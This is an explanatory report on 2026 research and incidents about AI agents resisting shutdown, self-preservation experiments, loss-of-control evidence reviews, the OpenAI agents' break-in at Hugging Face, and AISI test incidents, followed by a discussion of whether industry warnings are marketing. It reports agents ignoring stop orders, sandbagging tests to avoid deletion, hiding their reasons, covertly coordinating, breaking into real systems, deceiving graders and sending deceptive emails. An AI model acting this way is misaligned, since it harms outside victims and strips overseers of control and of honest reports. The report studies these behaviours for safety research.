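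The researchers reviewed the 86 cases with the help of other AI models and judged 83 to be shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the approved procedure first. Two Gemini models were responsible for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved procedure was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder of the rules, and also to 4 of 18 when they gave agents an accepted way to report that they were stuck. Agents may be less likely to break the rules if they are allowed to report failure.

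Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, while monitoring its staff's use of the model, the company found cases where it worked around safety controls or launched other agents without permission checks. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic judged that these actions, too, served the user's task rather than any independent goal.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone simply tells an agent to stop, which none of the work above does. It ran 63,000 tests with seven models, each inserting a shutdown request partway through a recording of coding work. The agent could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. Thornley, whose theorems suggest that useful agents will often care about shutdown, is a co-author.

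Agents failed to stop in 0.8% and 3.6% of the tests built from two standard sets of coding tasks, and in 1.4% of those built from real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model whose weights are public, did worst, failing to stop in 11.7% of the tests from one of the sets. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each failed in at most 0.3% of the tests in each of the three groups of tests.

Failures were much more common without the signature check. On the set where Qwen did worst, its failure rate rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. But refusing an unverified request can be sensible, because an attacker could plant a false one in the material an agent reads. When Biyani and colleagues planted false requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Fable 5 in one. Without a way to check who is asking, a model that is more suspicious of shutdown requests is harder to sabotage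 but also harder for its owner to stop.

Verifying the request did not prevent every failure. In real developers' sessions, 61% of failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In some of these, the agent agreed to stop but mistakenly chose the response for postponing. In others, the agent put its task first. One order to stop mentioned that Kimi K3's budget was running out, and the model took the order as a reason to finish quickly.

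Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could score perfectly on their test while manipulating its operator into never asking it to stop. Their test also covers only goals given in instructions, so it doesn't show how a model with lasting goals from training would behave.

### When the decision is left to the agent

Zhang and colleagues studied a less clear-cut situation in their test, SURVAIVAL. A simulated person and an agent find a problem, and the agent learns that solving it will lead to its shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The person then leaves the decision to the agent. For example, an agent that checks doses for a hospital pharmacy has to report its own faults, even though the report will get it deactivated.

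Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 conversations across 15 models. In 70% of those cases, or nearly a fifth of all conversations, the step the person needed never happened. In most of the rest, the agent objected or delayed but then complied. The self-preservation rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Most of the scenarios put agents under heavy pressure, for instance by making deletion permanent and having nobody review what the agent did. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 12 scenarios, relaxing one pressure at a time, to see which pressures mattered. Replacing deletion with a restricted mode that kept the agent's data had the largest effect. It halved the share of conversations in which self-preservation blocked the necessary step, from 24% to 12%. Assuring the agent that others could cover its work lowered the share to about 16%. Telling it that an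 outside reviewer would see everything made no significant difference.

Agents resisted some decisions more than shutdown. They showed self-preservation in 69% of conversations when the decision was to give up access or computing power, while accepting shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine kinds of decision. A developer who tests only shutdown could therefore miss the situations where a model is least cooperative.

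The results also depended on whether the agent had to carry out the step itself. When it did, it often agreed and then delayed the step or never took it. Agents showed self-preservation 30% of the time in this setup, and in 82% of those cases the step was not taken. When the step would happen unless the agent intervened, self-preservation was slightly more common, at 35%, but agents prevented the step in fewer than half of those cases. A shutdown that takes effect by default is therefore safer than one that relies on the agent, though an owner still has to watch for interference.

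The overall figure depends on some debatable choices. The simulated person stays silent after handing over the decision, but a real manager would probably repeat the request. Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates, at 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues counted this as delay because the person had delegated the decision, though they acknowledge that handing it back can be reasonable. Many people would prefer an agent that declined to make such a decision about itself.

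### Protecting itself or protecting the work

To find out what agents were protecting, Zhang and colleagues also wrote pairs of scenarios that kept the decision the same but changed who would bear its cost. The table shows how often agents avoided doing what the rules or the person required:

| Decision | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a deception detector | It will monitor the agent: 21% | It will monitor another AI or a person: 7% |
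| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion: 24% | The score changes nothing: 5% |
| Delete the agent's own memory | The memory holds a clinic's only notes: 54% | It holds no such notes: 10% |
| Choose which services survive a cost cut | An ordinary tool would go: 64% | The agent would go: 51% |

The first two pairs are the best evidence that concern for a task doesn't fully explain the behavior. Deliberately giving wrong answers doesn't help an agent complete a knowledge test, yet agents did this almost five times as often when a good score would lead to their deletion. Unclear instructions don't easily explain the difference either, since both versions asked the agent to take the test.

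The remaining two pairs point the other way. Agents were much more reluctant to delete their memory when it contained notes that a free clinic needed. In the cost-cutting scenario, they protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves (64% versus 51%, a difference that was not statistically significant). Behaviour that looks like self-preservation can therefore have more than one cause, even within one experiment.

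The reasons agents gave are consistent with this. They cited their own fate in 37% of cases of self-preservation, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, cases citing their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all conversations, while those citing the task stayed at 12%. When agents were assured that others could cover their work, cases citing the task halved and the others did not change. These changes are what one would expect if the stated reasons were partly true, though agents can give false reasons.

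Agents did not always share their reasons. The researchers had the private reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for 79 conversations in which it showed self-preservation. In 35 of them, the reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but the agent told the person so in only 17.

The models' behavior in these experiments could still be role-play. Pretraining data contain many stories about machines that fear deletion, and a model may continue such a story without any lasting goal of its own. The immediate result is the same either way. The distinction matters more for the larger argument about loss of control, because a model would pursue a lasting goal across settings but might drop a role when the setting changes.

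### Why the results differ so much

Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in three of these studies, with very different results:

| Situation | Study | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides its own fate | Zhang and colleagues | 64% |
| A shortcut would help with the task | Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | 16.7% |
| An unidentified sender orders it to stop | Biyani and colleagues | 4–6.7% |
| An operator it can identify orders it to stop | Biyani and colleagues | 0–1.1% |

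Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Zhang and colleagues count an agent as resisting if it protests and then complies, whereas Biyani and colleagues record only whether it stops. But the rate of resistance also falls as the agent's instructions become clearer. In the maths experiments, too, the models complied far more often once they were told which request took priority.

How clear the instructions are may also explain why threats to the agent matter in some experiments and not in others. In Google DeepMind's experiment, a threat of replacement had no effect on models explicitly told to put shutdown first. In SURVAIVAL, where agents had no such order, they were much more likely to block a step that deleted them than one that restricted them. Threats may matter mainly when the instructions leave the choice open, but no one has tested this directly, and the studies differ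 in too many other ways to confirm it.

Models also respond differently to the same change. The share of conversations in which Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked the step fell by 39 percentage points when restriction replaced deletion, but the share for Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Researchers who tested only one of these models would reach opposite conclusions about whether threats matter, depending on which one they tested.

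Models from the same company can behave very differently. Google's models had both the highest and the lowest rates in SURVAIVAL, and Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest while the smaller Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest. Results on one test may also be a poor guide to results on another, since Anthropic's recent models no longer resort to blackmail, yet Haiku 5.5 still had a high rate in SURVAIVAL. It mostly argued or stalled, and it rarely deceived anyone or interfered directly. Its safety training may have removed the malicious forms of resistance without making it willing to accept every decision about itself.

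In Palisade's 2025 experiment, the most capable models resisted most. In SURVAIVAL, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, among the newest models tested, had the three lowest rates of resistance. Resistance therefore doesn't simply increase as models improve. These models may resist less because they had better safety training or because they are better at recognising tests. Zhang and colleagues doubt that test recognition explains most of their results, because telling agents they were being evaluated reduced self-preservation only from 68% to 60%.

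## What tests and incidents show about real use

The shutdown experiments show what models did in situations that researchers designed. A company that gives an agent access to its servers needs to know what the agent will do there, which is harder to find out. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, calls tests for misalignment "still nascent". Testing for misalignment is more difficult than testing for capability because it has to show whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, not just what it can do.

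Until the summer of 2026, people argued about this mostly from staged tests. Then, in July, agents under evaluation attacked real organisations.

### The comparison with ape-language research

A year earlier, researchers at AISI had criticised the staged tests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

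Attempts to teach apes language seemed to go well at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But her trainers had raised her like a child, and researchers tended to write down the most impressive signs without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace had hoped to prove that apes could use language, but his results ended the field's funding.

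Summerfield and colleagues find four similar faults in research on scheming:

- **Reliance on anecdotes.** In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test that keeps out bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because GPT-4 could not use the web.
- **Missing hypotheses and control conditions.** In one experiment, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. This can't distinguish a model that strategically hides its abilities from one that follows instructions.
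- **Weak theory.** Researchers have no agreed account of what would count as scheming. A model that has to finish a task at all costs and also shut down has conflicting instructions. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to a model that has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. Nobody would find it alarming if that model wavered.
- **Exaggerated interpretation.** Words such as "pretending" imply beliefs and intentions that the experiments don't establish. An actor can play a gangster convincingly, but this says little about how the actor behaves offstage.

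They add that most of these papers come from a small, close-knit group of researchers who already worry about powerful AI, which makes wishful interpretation more likely. They do not conclude that scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and say they want better methods because the risk is serious.

Later shutdown studies have addressed some of these criticisms. They report rates over hundreds or thousands of runs instead of striking transcripts. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also used proper controls, changing one condition at a time. Google DeepMind's researchers directly tested the most mundane explanation, that the instructions were unclear.

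The theory has improved less. Researchers now distinguish a model that protects its task from one that protects itself, but they still have no accepted way to tell role-play from a lasting goal. Because researchers choose the situations they test, even a well-controlled experiment can't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use.

### How strong the published studies are

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape its developers' control. They assessed whether each study measures the property it claims to measure (construct validity), whether it covers the whole of that property (content validity), and whether the result would hold outside the experiment (external validity). Three authors scored each study independently and settled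 differences by majority vote.

They rated six of the properties "weakly plausible": strategic deception, reward hacking (scoring well in ways the developers did not intend), self-preservation, agency, persuasion and the learning of unintended goals. Autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers and keeps running, was rated only "speculative" because the two studies of it supported opposite conclusions. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible", though more generous scoring could change that to "weakly plausible".

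Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible" too. This grade describes the evidence, not the probability of the danger. A serious and likely danger would get the same grade if researchers had studied it only in artificial settings. Uuk and colleagues did not calculate the grade from the other eight grades, since nobody has a tested model of how the properties would combine.

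The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the newest models in the shutdown studies and all the incidents of 2026. Three of its six authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development. Any resulting bias would probably have raised the grades, yet no property got the highest grade. The review also says its selection probably favoured studies with striking results. The institute's views might have had more influence on the policy advice, which is to treat weak evidence as a reason to investigate further rather than to dismiss the risk.

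No study in the review had high external validity, and this may never change for the most dangerous behaviour, because a responsible researcher can't release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads. Accidents can provide evidence that no ethical experiment could, although nobody controls the conditions.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness can make a test understate or overstate how often a model misbehaves. A model that expects a grader to mark it down for misbehaving may behave better in the test than elsewhere. Claude Opus 4, for example, blackmailed the fictional supervisor far less often when it described the events as an evaluation. But a model that takes a scenario for a game may do things it would not do to real people.

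If researchers discard only the runs in which a model mentions being tested, they may keep others in which it recognised the test without saying so. It is also hard to measure how often models recognise tests. Summerfield and colleagues object to the common method of showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from an evaluation. A model may be good at sorting transcripts and still not recognise when it is being tested itself.

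A model can also do real damage by mistaking a live system for a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later counted four. In all of them, according to Anthropic, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet. An attack by a model misinformed in this way is weak evidence that it would knowingly harm anyone, but it does show that developers can't rely on a model to notice when a test is affecting real systems.

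### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The largest incident began as a test at OpenAI and ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published its own account, and two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research published another, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

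OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work separately, but some discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used the service this way, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

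OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the trouble had started weeks earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May and June | Agents in training find ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this in late May. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage. OpenAI rebuilds the service, which wipes the messages, and restarts its tests. |
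| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed online, then spread through the company's servers. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert prompts an investigation, and OpenAI starts stopping the tests. |
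| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident. |

The agents divided the work among themselves. The agent that started the board was running out of its computing budget, so it passed its notes to another agent with a much larger budget, which then gave out hundreds of assignments. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. But the group was often disorganised. Agents ignored one another's requests to pause, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

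### What the agents were trying to achieve

The agents were trying to pass the test, but many had tasks that were probably impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out what the flags were without solving the tasks. However, they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had got the flags as well. They aimed to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool the scorer.

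OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so they gained nothing from the attack.

METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping the group. METR did not check these classifications carefully.

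In this case, evaluation awareness made the behaviour worse. The agents knew that something would grade them, and much of their misconduct was an attempt to deceive the grader. Agents falsified records in at least 7% of the transcripts METR examined, though all the cases it found were small trials. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people.

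Many agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real person because it considered the email social engineering. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

The agents' attitude to their own survival bears most directly on the shutdown claim. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, because the results might help others to pass. They were often close to the end of their budgets or believed they had already spoiled their chances. Several were reluctant, and one tried to put its experiment off for two hours before apparently giving in to pressure from another agent. A strong drive for individual survival would not produce this behavior, which is closer to Bostrom's idea of a copied program that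 cares more about its goal than about surviving. Agents that readily accept their own end could still be hard to control as a group.

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training reinforced the cheating. Nobody had given the agents a scenario with a corrupt executive or an imminent deletion, so the criticism that researchers contrive dramatic situations does not apply.

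The agents were still working under unusual conditions, with very large computing budgets and without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. OpenAI later tested ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software and found that they could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore weak evidence about what ChatGPT customers should expect, but much stronger evidence about research inside AI companies, which often use their newest models before anyone outside has seen them.

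METR's account also has limits. Its team spent only six days at OpenAI, and although the two sides agreed on the questions, OpenAI defined the period under review and could remove non-public information. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and caught it making mistakes. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) suggests that people may now need AI to understand what other AI systems are doing. Chan and colleagues and Kokotajlo warn about this loss of oversight, which here affected the investigation as well as the original work.

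### How the agents were stopped

The published accounts do not describe anyone telling the agents to stop, so the incident was not a test of shutdown resistance. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, including those of the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. When Hugging Face withdrew its credentials the next day, the agents that METR quotes decided to wait or told the others that the access no longer worked.

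Ordinary measures such as cancelling passwords and ending processes therefore worked once people used them, but people first had to notice that something was wrong, which was harder. OpenAI's alert came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and by then the agents were deep inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it was not using that system on these tests.

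Some observers suspect that the agents got further. The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up "persistent rogue internal deployments" after 12 July. Outsiders can't rule this out, because METR's inquiry covered events only up to 13 July. But it remains unconfirmed, and OpenAI's account mentions no such deployments.

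Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and OpenAI uses the same phrase. The phrase is fair as a warning that agents can cooperate to get past their limits, but the attack is weaker evidence for the lasting networks of escaped agents that Chan and colleagues fear. Such networks would require agents to keep themselves running on computers their developers don't control, and neither investigation reports that the agents did this.

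### The UK government's test

A few days later, AISI had an incident of its own. It ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to The Record, Anthropic's model created false identities, sent deceptive emails to developers and tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer who received the code rejected it. In a statement quoted by Willison, AISI said the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, harmed nobody. The activity went on from 25 to 28 July, but AISI contained it within about an hour of discovering it.

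AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet. They therefore broke fewer explicit rules than OpenAI's agents had. But impossible tasks can't explain everything they did. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in some runs the agent immediately tried the harmful route, even though it had instructions for solving the challenge as intended.

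When AISI disclosed the incident in August, it could not say at what point the model had understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Anthropic said it was working with AISI to find out. The attacks alone therefore can't show that the model would knowingly harm real people.

The agents carried out attacks in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but this rate applies only to hacking challenges without safeguards. AISI saw no clear sign that agents would do the same outside tests. The agents were also trying to complete a challenge, so their actions don't show whether they would have obeyed an order to stop.

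### What users report

Evidence from ordinary use is less dramatic and harder to count. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for conversations with AI systems that users had posted as screenshots or links. From more than 183,420 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. In some, coding agents got round safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work. In others, models ignored direct instructions or lied to users.

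The study's broad definition includes behaviour that is only "scheming-related", such as openly breaking an instruction, so not all of the 698 incidents involve secret plotting. The study does answer the objection that such behaviour occurs only in laboratories, since these users were trying to get work done and had not set out to provoke a model.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. Growing use of agents might explain it, because more sessions would produce more failures even if each session was as safe as before. Users also choose what to post, and a screenshot can be faked.

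Dividing 698 by 183,420 would not give a failure rate either, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for posts that contained words connected with scheming. To calculate a rate, they would need to know how many sessions went normally, and only the companies have that figure. Anthropic's figure for how often its model got round controls while working for its staff is the kind of number missing elsewhere, but it covers only behaviour that the company's monitoring can detect.

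## Whether the warnings are marketing

Companies that sell AI supply most of the figures on automated research, and their executives issue many of the best-known warnings about it. Some critics suspect that the warnings are marketing. They may mean that frightening claims advertise a product as powerful, that such claims help companies win rules that burden smaller rivals, or that alarm brings money and attention to groups that study AI safety. Each charge needs to be tested separately, because a company could use warnings to advertise its product without seeking rules that burden its rivals.

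### Who makes the charges

The charge that such warnings are marketing drew attention in June 2026, when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. The company had filed confidentially to go public a week earlier, and its valuation had recently reached $965 billion, overtaking OpenAI's. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that some observers wondered whether the essay was "also a way to stir up hype before the company's public debut".

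Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has alleged it for over a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

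Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei's essay of November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks's argument that the proposed rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion, that the companies want rules "to cement their market position and block new competitors".

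In March 2026 Sacks said Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group. This is a large concession, because if Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, the warnings are not a sales tactic, though Sacks may still be right that their rules are too heavy.

Summerfield and colleagues make a milder, academic version of the charge about safety groups. They complain that researchers who were already worried write most of the papers on scheming, but their concern is wishful interpretation, not money.

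Most rival executives have joined in the warnings. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's call in September. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, names Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a dissenter. But someone can oppose a slowdown without thinking that the people asking for it are insincere.

### Warnings as advertisements

If the warnings are marketing, we would expect companies to issue them when they have something to sell, to emphasize how powerful their models are, and to lose little by doing so.

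The June essay fits the expected timing well. The November essay came eleven days after Anthropic went public on 19 November, the date given in Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei's September essay has a more obvious trigger, since OpenAI and METR had published their accounts of the Hugging Face break-in 17 days earlier. Anthropic raises money and releases models so often that most things it publishes will come shortly before or after one of these events. A fair test would compare all its warnings, including those that attracted no notice, with all its launches and fundraising rounds.

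The same statements often serve as both warnings and marketing. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Clark said the aim in June was to "socialize the concept" and reach lawmakers early. He also said that faster AI progress was especially promising for science and medicine. His remarks could strike a legislator as a warning and an investor as a forecast of growth.

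On the day of Amodei's November essay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The disclosure, too, was both a warning and a demonstration of ability. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but VandeHei and Allen report that it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. Publicity alone would probably not have alarmed specialists that much.

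The companies also choose which internal figures to publish, and the share of code that AI writes sounds far more dramatic than METR's estimate of the overall speed-up. But Anthropic warned against treating its code figures as a measure of productivity.

Headlines then make the claims stronger. The headline on Nolan's article said that Anthropic "urges a global pause", but the essay supported only a coordinated, conditional one. VandeHei and Allen's column ran under the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" two days after Amodei again rejected stopping AI development. In both cases the exaggeration came from the newsroom, though it would still benefit a company that wanted attention.

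Critics can make a stronger case from Anthropic's own conduct. In February 2026 the company scrapped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". Four months later the company was discussing a worldwide pause. These positions are consistent, because a joint pause avoids the problem Kaplan described, but they also mean that Anthropic called for restraint under conditions that nobody expected to arise soon.

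Staff's private views are harder to explain as marketing. Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. If executives were exaggerating a danger they didn't believe in, the people who work with the models would probably be less worried than the executives publicly claim to be.

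### Rules that burden rivals

A company pursuing regulatory capture would probably propose rules that cost small firms more, relative to their size, than they cost the company. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote in August that Anthropic instead tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies".

His proposed waiting period supports his position, because it applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so a start-up well behind the leaders would not have to wait. Audits and risk assessments would be a proportionally greater burden on small companies, because much of the work is the same whether a company has fifty employees or five thousand. Sacks's objection is therefore reasonable if the law defines "frontier" too broadly.

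On 16 October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been confidentially circulating in Congress, which showed what the company was asking for in private. The draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks's complaint that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing power gets cheaper. But Sacks also wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", and a threshold that rose over time would largely achieve that.

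Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under Anthropic's version, the Commerce Department could block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

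Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the draft told the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but not the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also have overridden several state laws on frontier AI and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thought it arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today, and wrote that it "reads like Anthropic's business interests winning out". He thought its provisions on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research were better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

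The part about auditors fits Sacks's theory badly. Outside evaluators would have certified themselves, without a licence, and the company under review could have paid them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. His objection is a good reason to doubt the audits, but cheap, undemanding audits would also do little to keep start-ups out of the market.

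The draft looks more like an attempt to protect Anthropic from the government than an attempt to exclude rivals. In June the government had forced the company's best models off the market for about three weeks. Hashim quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. This motive is still self-interested, and it can weaken safety law just as much.

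Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put months-old proposals into legislative language because policymakers had asked to see it. He said it left out things the company would like to see in law, partly because ideas such as pacing were new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that a company circulating a bill shows what it is asking for, so the draft still revealed terms Anthropic could accept. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

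Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's essay asked for considerably more, in passages that Lifland quotes:

| | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or evaluators they license |
| When the government may block a model | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster above a set size | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |
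| How it may do so | By petitioning a federal court | Through a defined administrative process |
| Whether it may block internal training | Not among the powers reported | Yes |

The change could reflect the criticism, new thinking about pacing, or a difference between what Anthropic says publicly and what it expects Congress to pass. An essay isn't binding, so the next text Anthropic gives to legislators should help show which explanation is right.

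### Alarm as a source of funding

A nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk has less reason to exist if the risk turns out to be small. If this incentive distorts its work, it is unlikely to publish many findings that make AI look weak or the danger remote.

Several groups have published findings that weaken the case for the warnings. In METR's 2025 trial, AI tools slowed developers down, and a review co-written by Future of Life Institute staff rated the evidence for loss of control only "weakly plausible". These examples don't rule out bias in what the groups choose to study. A team that looks only for dangerous behaviour will mostly report dangerous behaviour, even if it reports each result honestly.

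Such groups need access as well as funding. METR depends on the companies for access, which could make it gentler with them, the opposite of what critics allege.

### What the warnings have cost

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the person giving it accepts a loss that a cynic would not. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed that this would forfeit shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said that it would not take back former employees' vested shares. He now leads a group whose influence depends on interest in AI risk, but he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign.

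*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement in July, carried much less risk for its 1,386 signatories. It did not ask for an actual slowdown, and senior executives were among those who signed.

Many of the people who give the warning have no product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the fullest statement of the case for an intelligence explosion, and the newsletter that published Hashim's article quotes Bengio advising people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. Good, Omohundro and *Corrigibility* made the central arguments before there was a product to advertise. Agreement among these people supports the reasoning more than the numbers, because outsiders have to estimate the present pace of AI research from the companies' data.

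Companies have also published things that embarrass them. The Hugging Face incident is a mixed example, because the victim had already noticed the intruders and OpenAI could hardly have hidden its part for long. OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra secretly did worse work on safety research is better evidence. No outsider could have forced that disclosure, and customers who read that the model invents obstacles and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this have a reason to buy from another company.

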